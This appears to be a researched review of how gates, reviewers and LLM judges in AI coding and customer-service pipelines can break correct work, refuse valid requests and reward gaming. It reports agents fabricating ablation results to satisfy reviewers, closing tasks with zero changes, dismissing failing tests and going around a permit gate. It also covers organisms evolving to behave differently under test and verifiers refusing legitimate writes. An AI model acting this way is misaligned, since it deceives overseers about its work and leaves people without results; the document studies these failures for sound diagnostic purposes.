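A repair can do damage even when the objection is correct. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent (the implementer) fixes a bug, a second reviews the patch, and a third (the fixer) acts on the review. Each agent worked in a separate environment and could not see the others' conversations. Imbue ran the implementer on 175 Python tasks selected from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes, and used subsets of these tasks for its experiments with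 review.

In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser read colour values. The reviewer correctly objected that the patch had no tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, and an existing test then failed. Sonnet noted the failure, judged it unrelated to its changes and submitted the patch.

Across the tasks that Imbue ran through the whole pipeline, the mean score did not change significantly, and in more than 70 per cent of trials the score did not change at all. Some of those trials improved the code in ways the benchmark's tests do not measure. One fixer, for example, stopped a program from repeating its set-up each time someone asked for its version number. Other trials raised the score. On a task for the automation tool Ansible, the implementer's patch passed 22 of 23 tests, and all four combinations of fixer and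 review format brought it to 23.

To isolate breakage, Imbue took 15 tasks on which the implementer had already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on eight, six of which were requests for more tests. After the fixers acted on the reviews, one of the 15 tasks had got worse. Their scores could not improve, so the result measures only breakage, not the net effect of review. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 32 per cent.

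Imbue then varied how much of the review the fixer saw. Full comments included the reviewer's reasoning and ran to more than 6,000 characters, while summaries had fewer than 1,000. Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after full comments and 19 after summaries. Opus changed an average of 11 and 9. In the worst example, Ansible code had passed 16 of 17 tests, and the reviewer objected to a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given the summary, Sonnet addressed all three objections in four lines and the score stayed the same. Given the full comments, it restructured eight files and the score fell to 8 of 17. Imbue attributes this to the longer analysis, which it says gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong.

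In a related study with more programs, Reitich had a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them. When its prompt also included material from another model, intended to help, it broke 100. The programs, the revising model and the core instruction were the same both times.

The wording of the instruction also mattered in Imbue's pipeline. The original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues in the review, while softer versions told it to act only when confident or to skip anything it could not fix safely. The softer versions all reduced Sonnet's excess edits and removed its worst regressions, but Opus behaved much as before. Imbue gives no counts for this comparison, but Zhang's experiment on the reading questions supports the same conclusion. Eleven models revised the same first answers under five instructions. Average accuracy fell under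 all five, least under the neutral one, and the more forceful instructions to switch answers added more breakages than fixes.

### False errors from a validator

An ordinary program can raise false objections, just as a model can. Chaves and colleagues built a system to connect business software, and its validator rejected correct programs for four recurring reasons. It did not recognise some references to the platform's global variables. It treated certain field names as function calls. It evaluated expressions with empty placeholder values and then reported that the conversion had failed. Its grammar also rejected a valid way of referring to the current item in a loop.

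The developers report that, while they were building the system, making a repair in response to every validator message damaged correct steps, though they give no count. The finished system therefore sorts the messages before acting on them.

Their formal comparison does not settle how much that choice matters. The system they replaced rewrote a program until the validator found no more problems or the run reached a limit. On 32 held-out cases in November 2026, the difference between the two systems depended on how the researchers defined a pass.

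| How a pass was decided | New system minus old, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Validator's verdict as it stood, plus a successful run | −9.4 (−18.8 to −1.6) |
| Known false errors ignored, plus a successful run | −1.6 (−4.7 to 0.0) |
| New system's test procedure applied to both | +10.9 (2.3 to 20.3) |
| The same, not counting failures caused by thin test data | +4.7 (−0.8 to 11.7) |

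The gap between the first two rows comes from one false error, about global variables. It affected 11 programs from the new system and one from the old, and all 12 ran successfully. Scoring the systems by the validator's raw verdict would have penalised the new one for leaving correct steps alone. But the old system passed every held-out case when the known false errors were ignored, so the damage seen in development did not show up in its final pass rate. The new system was much cheaper and faster, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute that to the repair policy.

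Chaves and colleagues also tested their new system without its two critic stages, in which a model looks for faults and proposes changes. On 14 development cases, removing the critics cut cost by 34 per cent and build time by 28 per cent. The researchers detected no difference in the pass rate, though the interval was wide (−14.9 to +8.9 points). However, the score for business rules implemented fell by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop that someone looking only at cost and pass rate would have missed. The score is weak evidence of quality because it comes from an LLM judge that nobody had checked against human ratings, but the fall was well outside the range of chance. As a safeguard, the system rejected any proposal from the critics that worsened the results of its automatic checks.

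### Tests that agents write

Coding agents often have no test for the bug they are working on, so they write one and repair the code until it passes. If the test expects the wrong behaviour, a correct patch will fail it, and the agent will keep changing code that was already right.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, measured this by giving the same repair agent tests from different sources. A separate agent wrote a test from the bug report, and the system accepted the test only if it failed on the original faulty code. The repair agent, which could not alter the test, then had up to five chances to revise its patch. The researchers measured test quality by how often a test both failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' own fix. The repair agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small model with downloadable weights, and the tasks were from SWE-bench Verified.

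| Source of the tests | Tests that accept the developers' fix and reject the faulty code | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | – | 69.4% |

The resolved rates are averages over three repair runs, although each source wrote its tests only once. A patch that passed the test was submitted unchanged, as it would have been with no test, so the loss of 3.9 points must come from revisions made after a test had failed. Over 500 tasks, those revisions broke about 20 more patches than they fixed. The repair agent could submit a patch that failed the test if it thought the test was wrong, but this did not prevent the loss.

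The same loop improved results when the tests were better. GPT-5.6, a strong model, rose from 81.5 to 85.7 per cent with tests it had written itself. On the harder SWE-bench Pro it gained only 0.7 points, whereas the benchmark's hidden tests would have added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that bugs in that benchmark involve more separate behaviours than one generated test covers.

Tests written after the code carry a different risk, because the model may treat the program's current behaviour as correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three scientific and data-analysis libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8 to 17 per cent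 of the new tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2 to 5 per cent revealed it. In a SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

Common test-writing tools make this worse by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. This gate would have kept every test that enforced a fault and discarded every test that revealed one.

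When someone later corrects the fault, the test fails, and an agent instructed to get all tests passing would have a reason to put the fault back. Charoosaei and colleagues did not run such an agent, but they followed the tests through up to 49 later changes to each library. While the faulty code remained, at least 99.5 per cent of the tests continued to enforce it. These percentages may not carry over to other projects, because the planted faults are artificial, Haiku is a small model, and the study assumes that developers accept the tests unread.

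### People who edit a model's work

As language models get better, human editors may also have less room to improve what the models write. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Yale University with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale, and participants earned double pay for a task graded 5 or higher.

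With access to a model, people worked faster and the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91. But their work was about as good with the weakest model as with the strongest, even though the models' unaided work improved steadily with the computing power used to train them. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) reports that on the trial's analytical tasks, people averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, while the strongest models working alone averaged above 6. People therefore improved on the weakest models' work but submitted worse work than the strongest models could have produced alone.

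Fuqua concludes that people edited good drafts back towards the human average. Merali explains the result differently, saying that they aimed for a fixed standard and stopped there. The trial cannot distinguish either explanation from a simpler one, that many participants never asked the model for a complete draft. Participants were doing the task themselves with a chatbot available, not reviewing finished work. Because Merali assigned the models at random, the flat result across models is sound experimental evidence about assisted work. Testing whether a human reviewer lowers the quality of finished output would require a trial that randomises the review itself.

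## Blocking and delay: when the gate stops good work or uses up the budget

A repair loop can also end with nothing delivered if the gate keeps rejecting drafts until the agent runs out of attempts or gives up. This can happen even when the first draft was right. A gate that never rejects anything still takes time and money every time it runs.

### Three gates on a customer-service agent

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with gates that check an agent's actions before they take effect. The experiment used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can read and change a company's database. Some customers ask for things the company's written policy rules out, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify, and the agent should refuse. A change to the database is called a "write", and a "forbidden write" is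 one the agent makes when it should have changed nothing.

Im tested two agent models (GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025) on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, under four gate settings. Im ran every combination three times, for a total of 2,160 episodes, each a complete conversation with one customer.

The first setting had no gates. The second ran a verifier (GPT-4.1 mini with the policy document) in shadow mode, which means the pipeline recorded its verdict on each proposed write but made the write regardless. The third sent the verifier's objections back to the agent, which could redraft up to twice, but the last draft went ahead even if it failed. Only the fourth could block a write. If a draft still failed after the permitted corrections, the system stopped the episode and handed the customer to a human.

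Without gates, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1 per cent). Almost all of these were in the airline domain, where the rate was 19.3 per cent. The airline's policy has many conditions, and its tasks are designed to tempt the agent into breaking them. In retail, the agents made only two forbidden writes in 240 episodes, so the gates had very little to prevent.

Im then compared the setting without gates to the one with all of them, pairing episodes that had the same task and model. The table shows the number of discordant pairs, in which an outcome occurred under only one setting. "Success" here means that the agent made a write if the task called for one and made none if it didn't, whether or not the write had the right content.

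| Domain and agent | Forbidden write: only without gates / only with gates | Success: only without gates / only with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 9 / 9 | 21 / 14 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 11 / 4 | 21 / 20 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 | 1 / 0 | 17 / 4 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 / 2 | 19 / 10 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest trend was toward worse results with the gates. For GPT-4.1 in retail, 17 successes became failures and 4 failures became successes.

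In total, the runs with gates had 6 fewer forbidden writes but 30 fewer successes. By this measure an episode can fail only through a forbidden write or a missing one, so the agents must have left 36 more required writes undone. Im did not test these totals, so they only suggest a direction. But the same pattern appears for GPT-4.1 mini in the airline domain, the one row where the gates seemed to work as intended. Forbidden writes fell by 7, missing writes rose by 8, and the number of successes hardly changed.

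### Why the verifier refused valid requests

Im traced two failed episodes from the retail tasks with GPT-4.1. In both, the agent proposed a legitimate write and the verifier refused it for lack of evidence, although the full record contained that evidence.

The verifier received only a digest of the record, which a program built from the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If the digest was still longer than 6,000 characters, the program cut it to the last eight messages.

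In one episode, a customer wanted to change an order. The agent looked the order up, and the database returned 1,304 characters of data. The order's pending status came at character 950, so the digest left it out. The agent drafted a correct change, and the verifier rejected it. It then rejected four more drafts, each time on the ground that the conversation did not confirm the order's status. Redrafting could not help, because the problem was the incomplete digest. When the retries ran out, the gate blocked the write and ended the episode.

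The other customer, who had proved their identity early in the conversation, wanted to cancel an order and return goods. Five long database results then pushed the digest over its limit, and the program cut it to eight messages, which removed the identity check. The verifier rejected the requests three times, twice because it found no evidence of who the customer was. The agent then stopped proposing the write and replied without it. The system recorded no block and marked the episode as completed, although the customer's request had not been carried out.

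This defect could explain why the gates did worst in retail, where 59.4 per cent of database results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5 per cent in the airline domain. But Im confirmed the cause only in the two traced episodes. Im did not measure how much of the overall difference the defect accounts for, and did not rerun the experiment with the verifier fixed.

The gate ended only 15 episodes with an outright block, too few to account for all the missing writes. In the rest, the agent may have given up, as it did with the second customer, or the difference may be chance. An agent could also give up in the third setting, where the gate sends back objections but cannot block anything. An operator who counted only blocks would miss the cases where the agent gave up.

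Every rejection also uses part of the budget. The first customer's order took five verifier calls and several redrafts, all wasted. These costs are easy to leave out. Im's cost ledger omitted the verifier calls, so its total for the experiment was about 13 per cent too low.

### Judges that pass unfinished jobs

An LLM judge passed both conversations, which were polite and seemed to end normally, though neither customer got what they had asked for. A company that relied on such a judge to monitor its agent would not have noticed the damage its gate was doing.

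Im's study mainly compared ways of scoring an agent's work. The benchmark's native scoring checks the final database and the required actions against an answer key. Companies with live services seldom have an answer key, so many ask an LLM judge to read the transcript. GPT-4.1 mini judged each of the 2,160 episodes twice. It gave the same verdict both times for 98.2 per cent of the episodes, but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2 per cent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed.

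Im also tested a simple rule, the "boundary evaluator", which uses no language model. It checks whether the task called for a write and whether one took place, then compares the two. To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic scores, then settled their disagreements. They found 11 forbidden writes and 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything correctly. The judges in the table below read the full transcripts, with or without the company's policy.

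| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the two older models. It made GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, so strict that it caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Im used these judges only to score finished conversations. A judge with that error rate would block most of the good work if used as a gate, and testing it only on forbidden writes would not reveal the problem.

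The boundary evaluator did well on this table partly because it had information the judges lacked, namely whether each task called for a write according to the benchmark's answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify this in advance for each type of request, but that would be difficult for requests like cancellations, which an airline allows for some tickets and refuses for others. The evaluator also cannot check whether a write was the right one. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about a write, and the evaluator caught 24. In most of the episodes it missed, the task did call for a write, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

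The results come from two simulated businesses and one older family of agent models, with the smaller model as the verifier. A stronger verifier would probably have made fewer mistakes, but it still could not have read an order status that the digest had cut off.

### A permit gate on a software project

Im's gates caused harm by refusing valid work. A gate that correctly refuses bad work can also be a burden if other checks would have refused the same work. The software developer Meiklejohn removed a gate for this reason in April 2026. This evidence comes from observing a single project, with no comparison group.

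Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, an app where friends chat about concerts as they happen, with Anthropic's Claude writing much of the code. The agents kept acknowledging written rules and then breaking them, so Meiklejohn turned the rules into a gate. Every pull request needed a permit, a file stating which parts of the code the change could touch, how risky it was and which tests would show that it worked. Riskier changes also needed a proof file with the results of those tests and a digital fingerprint of the code tested. The gate blocked the change unless the permit covered it and any required proof was up to date.

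In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) recounts adding another safeguard each of the nine times the agents skipped, broke or went around the permit. One of these safeguards stopped everyone from uploading code, because every attempt regenerated the proof file and a new check then refused the upload because a file had changed.

Even after the gate was working properly, the app went down during a concert, and every page went blank. A change that added a small animation had made pages crash as soon as they finished loading. The tests had only checked the loading screen, and the gate let the change through with all its permits and proofs in order. To restore the earlier version in the normal way, Meiklejohn would have had to wait about ten minutes for the permit gate and the other automated checks, so he bypassed them and rolled back three releases directly at the hosting service.

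A week later, in *The Tax on the Happy Path* (2026), Meiklejohn counted what the gate had caught. In the last hundred or so runs of the automated checks, about a week of work, it had reported a failure four times. Each time, one of the tests listed in the permit had failed, and the project's ordinary test jobs had failed on the same pull request for the same reason. The gate's limits on scope and rules about risk, the only parts that no other check duplicated, had not blocked anything. At best, the gate had reported the four failures about five minutes before the ordinary tests did.

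The gate required more test runs as the amount of work grew. After each merge into the main branch (the shared version of the code), updating a pending change to match altered its fingerprint and invalidated its proof. The agent then had to rerun all the tests to renew the proof, and the ordinary jobs ran the same tests again. In a busy week, this could happen five or six times to a single pending change. Six updates meant twelve runs of the tests, half of them only for the gate. If every merge forces every pending change to renew its proof, doubling both the merges and the pending changes quadruples the number of renewals.

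Meiklejohn removed the gate, which was reasonable on these figures, but a week of data can't rule out that it would eventually have caught something. If the gate had a 3 per cent chance on each run of catching a problem the other checks missed, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no such catch in a hundred runs. The log also can't show whether the permits made the agents more careful about which files they touched. Meiklejohn published the count when he removed the gate, so it doesn't cover how the project fared afterwards. He still thinks agents should declare the scope and risk of a change, and that the mistake was enforcing this at merge time by repeating tests that were going to run anyway.

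### Formal approval in human organisations

Companies had similar trouble with approvals long before they used coding agents. To prevent failures, many large organisations require a senior manager or a change advisory board to approve changes to important software. The board is a committee from outside the team that wrote the change.

DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, surveys software professionals every year. *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents whose organisations required this kind of outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the lowest delivery performance. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that cause trouble and need immediate attention.

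One sentence in the report seems to contradict this. It says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that approval went with fewer failures. The sentence is probably a slip, because the next paragraph cites the same research for the opposite point. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which shares two authors with the 2019 report, is clearer. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it says that outside approval went with slower delivery and had no correlation with the change fail rate.

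According to DORA, approvals slow releases, so teams release their changes in larger batches. A larger batch has more in it that can go wrong. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation. If it is right, an approval step could cause some of the failures it is supposed to prevent.

The report says that formal approval has "a negative impact" and that adding more of it "will make things worse", but its evidence is a correlation between survey answers. Causation could run the other way, since, as DORA itself observes, organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Banks and hospitals may also have both strict approval rules and old systems that are hard to change. DORA's measure of performance includes speed, which partly explains the 2.6 figure, since an approval step that only made teams wait would push them towards the lowest group. The finding about failures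 is more informative, although a survey that finds no benefit does not prove there is none.

Evidence from British finance is consistent with change advisory boards stopping very little. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the industry's regulator, studied how firms manage changes to their technology. A summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), reports that boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes the FCA looked at from 2019, and that some boards had rejected none. Major changes were also twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

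A board with a high approval rate can still be useful. Teams may prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their work, or drop weak proposals before submitting them. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suggested that the boards act more like flight control, coordinating changes instead of checking their quality. The FCA also found that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management, so its review is not an argument against control in general.

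DORA doesn't recommend dropping approval either. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 finding. It advises teams to have a colleague review each change as they work and to use automated tests to catch faults early. It also says the normal process should be fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency, which Meiklejohn's gate was not on the night of the concert.

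DORA's later reports cover related questions. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) found that teams with faster code reviews had 50 per cent higher delivery performance, which is again a correlation. In *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with more changes delivered but also with less stable releases. More changes mean more waiting at any slow check, but less stable releases mean that a good check has more to catch. *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that code written with AI can pile up in front of manual security reviews, and says that testing and approval have to grow with the volume of code. The report offers this as advice, not as a new measurement of what approval does.

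*The Intervention Penalty* (2026) simulates human checkpoints for coding agents and finds that how often people intervene may predict a loss of performance better than differences in the agents' ability. But the simulation starts from a mathematical model of the penalty, so it shows what would follow if interruptions harmed agents in that way and does not measure the actual harm.

### Weighing unique catches against costs

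Meiklejohn suggests asking two questions about any gate. Does it catch failures that the other checks would miss? And does the total cost of passing it stay below the cost of whatever it prevents? Adding false rejections, which were not the problem at Zabriskie, gives a simple rule:

value of a gate = harm from the failures that only it catches − value of the good work it refuses − running cost − cost of delay

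The gate prevented no harm in Meiklejohn's week of data, so its value was negative, however few resources it used. Im's retail tasks had two forbidden writes to prevent in 240 episodes, so even a few false rejections could outweigh the benefit.

The rule can change the verdict on the shop's gate, whose tests stopped 12 bad patches and refused 8 good ones. Suppose the shop already has another check that would have stopped 9 of those 12 without refusing any good patches. The tests then add only 3 catches. If running the tests and waiting for them also loses as much value as one good fix provides, the total loss equals 9 good fixes. The gate then breaks even only if a bad patch does three times as much harm as a good fix does good, up from two-thirds as much.

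The harm from a delay depends on what is waiting. A ten-minute delay matters little for a new animation but a great deal for a fix when every page is blank, so an average waiting time understates the harm from a gate that also holds up emergency fixes. Letting changes bypass the gate reduces that harm but leaves them unchecked.

A gate's value depends on which other checks are running, because only the failures that no other check catches count in its favour. If two gates are identical, neither has any unique catches, so either one can be removed under the rule. Removing both would let through everything they had been stopping, so after removing one, the owner has to recount the other's unique catches before deciding whether to remove it too.

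## Changed incentives: when the producer works towards passing the check

The calculations so far show how a gate affects results when the producer's work stays the same. But a gate can also change the work, as Goodhart's law predicts, so that the pipeline produces more of whatever passes.

A producer can come to work towards passing the check in three ways. First, it may read the criterion or the gate's feedback during a run. The shop's agent, for example, sees that a test has failed and edits the patch until the test passes, whether or not the edits fix the customer's problem. Second, an outer loop can have a similar effect by keeping what passes. If the owner tries ten sets of instructions for the agent and keeps the set with the highest pass rate, this favours instructions that suit the tests, even if the agent never sees a test. Third, a developer may train the model on the gate's verdicts,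 which makes the kinds of answer that passed more likely.

All of these routes can occur without any intent to cheat. An agent that responds to feedback is following its instructions. Selection and training favour a patch that passes by accident as much as one that passes on merit.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

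In the model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus α times a measured result. The worker spends time t₁ on an unmeasured task and t₂ on a measured one. The burden on the worker depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and up to some point the worker is content to work without a bonus. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If α is above zero, each minute moved from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay without adding to the burden, so the worker spends all the time on the measured task.

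Suppose the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder renovates a house, and the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this form then pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016), in *Popular information*, a background article on Holmstrom's Nobel prize, make the same point about managers, whom a bonus for short-term cash flow can lead to neglect the company's long-term health.

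The result depends on the two tasks competing for attention. If work on the measured task makes the other one easier, the best bonus in the model is larger, because it helps both tasks.

An invented example shows the same pressure with a gate in place of a bonus. A producer splits one unit of effort between the part of the output that the gate checks (a) and the part that it doesn't (b = 1 − a). The quality of the output is √(ab).

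| | Checked part (a) | Unchecked part (b) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Gate requires a = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Producer that neglects the checked part | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

With the gate, the checked part rises by 60 per cent while quality falls by 20 per cent, so someone who watched only the checked part would report a large improvement.

The last row shows why people add gates. For a producer that neglects the checked part, the same requirement raises quality from 0.30 to 0.40, and any requirement between 0.1 and 0.9 would help. A larger effort budget can also make up for the loss. With about 11 per cent more effort, a producer could meet the requirement of 0.8 and still reach a quality of 0.5.

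The analogy with AI systems holds best where a fixed budget, such as a limit on steps or pages, forces a choice. It also holds because the pipeline responds only to what the gate measures.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A language model earns no wage and does not tire, and its owner can often buy more effort cheaply. In an outer loop, nothing has to decide how to divide its effort, because the loop does the selecting. A producer may also find a way to pass the check with almost no effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can allow for this, and they mention the manipulation of accounting figures, but the case above cannot, because it assumes that the checked part improves only through real work.

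### Feedback during a run

Inventing a result is one such way to pass. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement to the method, runs experiments and writes a new paper. The writing agent then revises the paper in three rounds, partly in response to reviews by language models. These reviews were not strictly a gate, because they could not block a paper, but producers in repair loops receive the same kind of comment.

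Reviewers sometimes objected that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change part of a method to see what it contributes. The writing agent often responded by inventing some, and the review score rose. The system finishes its experiments before the writing begins, so an honest revision could not have met the objection. The reviewers read only the paper, not the result files, so they could not tell an invented study from a real one.

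Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the agent not to invent data or results, and they gave it fuller, easy-to-read summaries of the real experiments. The summaries were particularly important, because the agent still tended to invent results when it had the instruction but too little real material. Even with both remedies, some finished papers described minor experiments that never took place. These tended to appear in the secondary analyses, where a human reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

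The review score was also a poor guide to which paper to keep. The system wrote 18 papers, six from each of three starting papers, and Miyai and colleagues scored them all with DeepReviewer, a separate model built to review research. In one group, the paper the researchers judged best scored 6. Others scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more false numbers and claims. A pipeline that submitted the highest-scoring paper would have chosen a less accurate one.

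Miyai and colleagues observed the fabrication while developing the system. They do not say how often it happened, and they did not compare it with fabrication in revisions made without feedback. Language models also invent things without feedback, so their report establishes that reviews can trigger fabrication, but not how much they increase it.

An agent may also make up its own criterion. In *ENVOPT*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a "research agent" reorganise the files and tools that a second agent works with, to cut the cost of the second agent's tasks without lowering its success rate. They gave the research agent practice tasks without an answer key so that it couldn't just write down the answers, but this meant it had to judge for itself whether the second agent's answers were still good.

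On one benchmark of office tasks, the research agent sometimes judged answers by their length or by whether they contained certain keywords. Li and colleagues report that this often hurt performance on held-out tasks. They noticed the problem when they scored the results on a separate set of tasks that did have an answer key, and they changed the agent's instructions to prevent it. This too is an observation from development. They did not compare the system with and without these proxies, and they give no figure for the loss.

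Their method as a whole cut the second agent's costs by an average of 48 per cent across five benchmarks, with similar or higher success rates. One safeguard was the scored set of tasks, which the research agent did not see. If costs on those tasks had risen after a round, or the success rate had dropped significantly, Li and colleagues stopped and went back to the previous version.

While working on a software library, the research agent also added its own gate, which made a test fail at once if a patch contained a particular piece of code. The gate saved time on the agent's current tasks. On the next batch, it rejected some correct fixes, and the second agent spent much more time finding a way around it, which did nothing to fix the bug. Li and colleagues discarded this change.

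The easiest way through a gate may be to submit nothing. GitAuto sells an automated service that finds weak tests in a customer's software and assigns an agent to improve them. In *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate*, Nishio describes a case in which the service flagged a test file. The tests ran every line of a function but checked only that it returned something. The function always did, so the tests would have passed even if it had been replaced by one that did no work. The agent looked at the file, reported that there was nothing to improve and closed the task. The gate checked only files that the agent had changed, and since there were none, it found no errors and passed the task.

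Nishio's team now rejects the agent's first attempt if it changes nothing. If the second attempt also changes nothing, the gate accepts it, because the service may have flagged the file by mistake. This prevents an endless loop, but it also lets an agent pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. When the agent does make changes, a language model now grades the new tests, but only after they pass the checks that need less computation.

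This is a single incident, reported by the company that sells the service, with no comparison. The gate probably didn't cause the agent to stop early, since the agent might have done so without one. The harm was that the system recorded the task as finished even though it had identified the tests as weak.

### Selection by an outer loop

A case from research on digital evolution shows how far selection can go even when the things being selected understand nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who let computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to study how such programs, called digital organisms, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to block every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster.

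Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no increase in speed.

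He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

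Lehman and colleagues tell this as an anecdote and don't report a run without the gate. Speeds would presumably have risen without it too, since organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. So the gate's main effect may have been to hide the increase, by favouring organisms that were fast everywhere except in the test.

The same collection includes a case from automated program repair that resembles GitAuto's. The repair system GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's fix made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

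Miyai and colleagues saw a subtler version in the experimental stage of their system, where a coding agent keeps changing a method until it beats the published one. One starting paper's method had to tell images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar kinds. The standard evaluation code feeds in the two groups in separate batches, and the agent often arrived at methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. Because every image in a batch came from the same group, the adjustment gave a false improvement that would not carry over to mixed images. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the agent's lack of knowledge of the field, and say a human expert would spot the error immediately. Again, no comparison was run without the requirement to beat the published method.

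Companies run an outer loop of this kind when they choose between versions of a customer-service agent. Simulated customers talk to each version, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested how well such scores reflect whether customers get what they came for. The study used about 3,700 conversations across 25 configurations of 14 models, mostly on tau2-bench, the benchmark that Im used.

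Three people who did not know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations for customer satisfaction. They rated 40 as satisfactory, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5 per cent). The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3 per cent, so a satisfactory rating did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded. Forty conversations is a small number, but the raters' scores for respect, clarity and perceived helpfulness were no more informative.

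An LLM judge was better at screening out failures when it could see the task and the agent's actions in the database, and when its instructions put policy and results first. Across the full set of conversations, 40.2 per cent of tasks failed. The failure rate was 20 per cent among the conversations this judge approved, and 32.7 per cent among those approved by a judge that saw only the conversation and rated how it felt.

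The better judge ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as their true success rates. But when two configurations' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it picked the worse one 31 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 12 to 50). For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Most choices between two versions of a working product are probably this close.

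Bodhwani and colleagues warn against tuning an agent's instructions to a satisfaction score, because that would raise a number unrelated to success. They did not test this, so it is a prediction from a correlation, but another of their experiments makes it more plausible. When they deliberately crippled an agent, for instance by limiting its steps, its success rate fell from 66 to 5 per cent while its satisfaction scores barely changed. Selecting agents by satisfaction would therefore have done little to screen out the crippled version.

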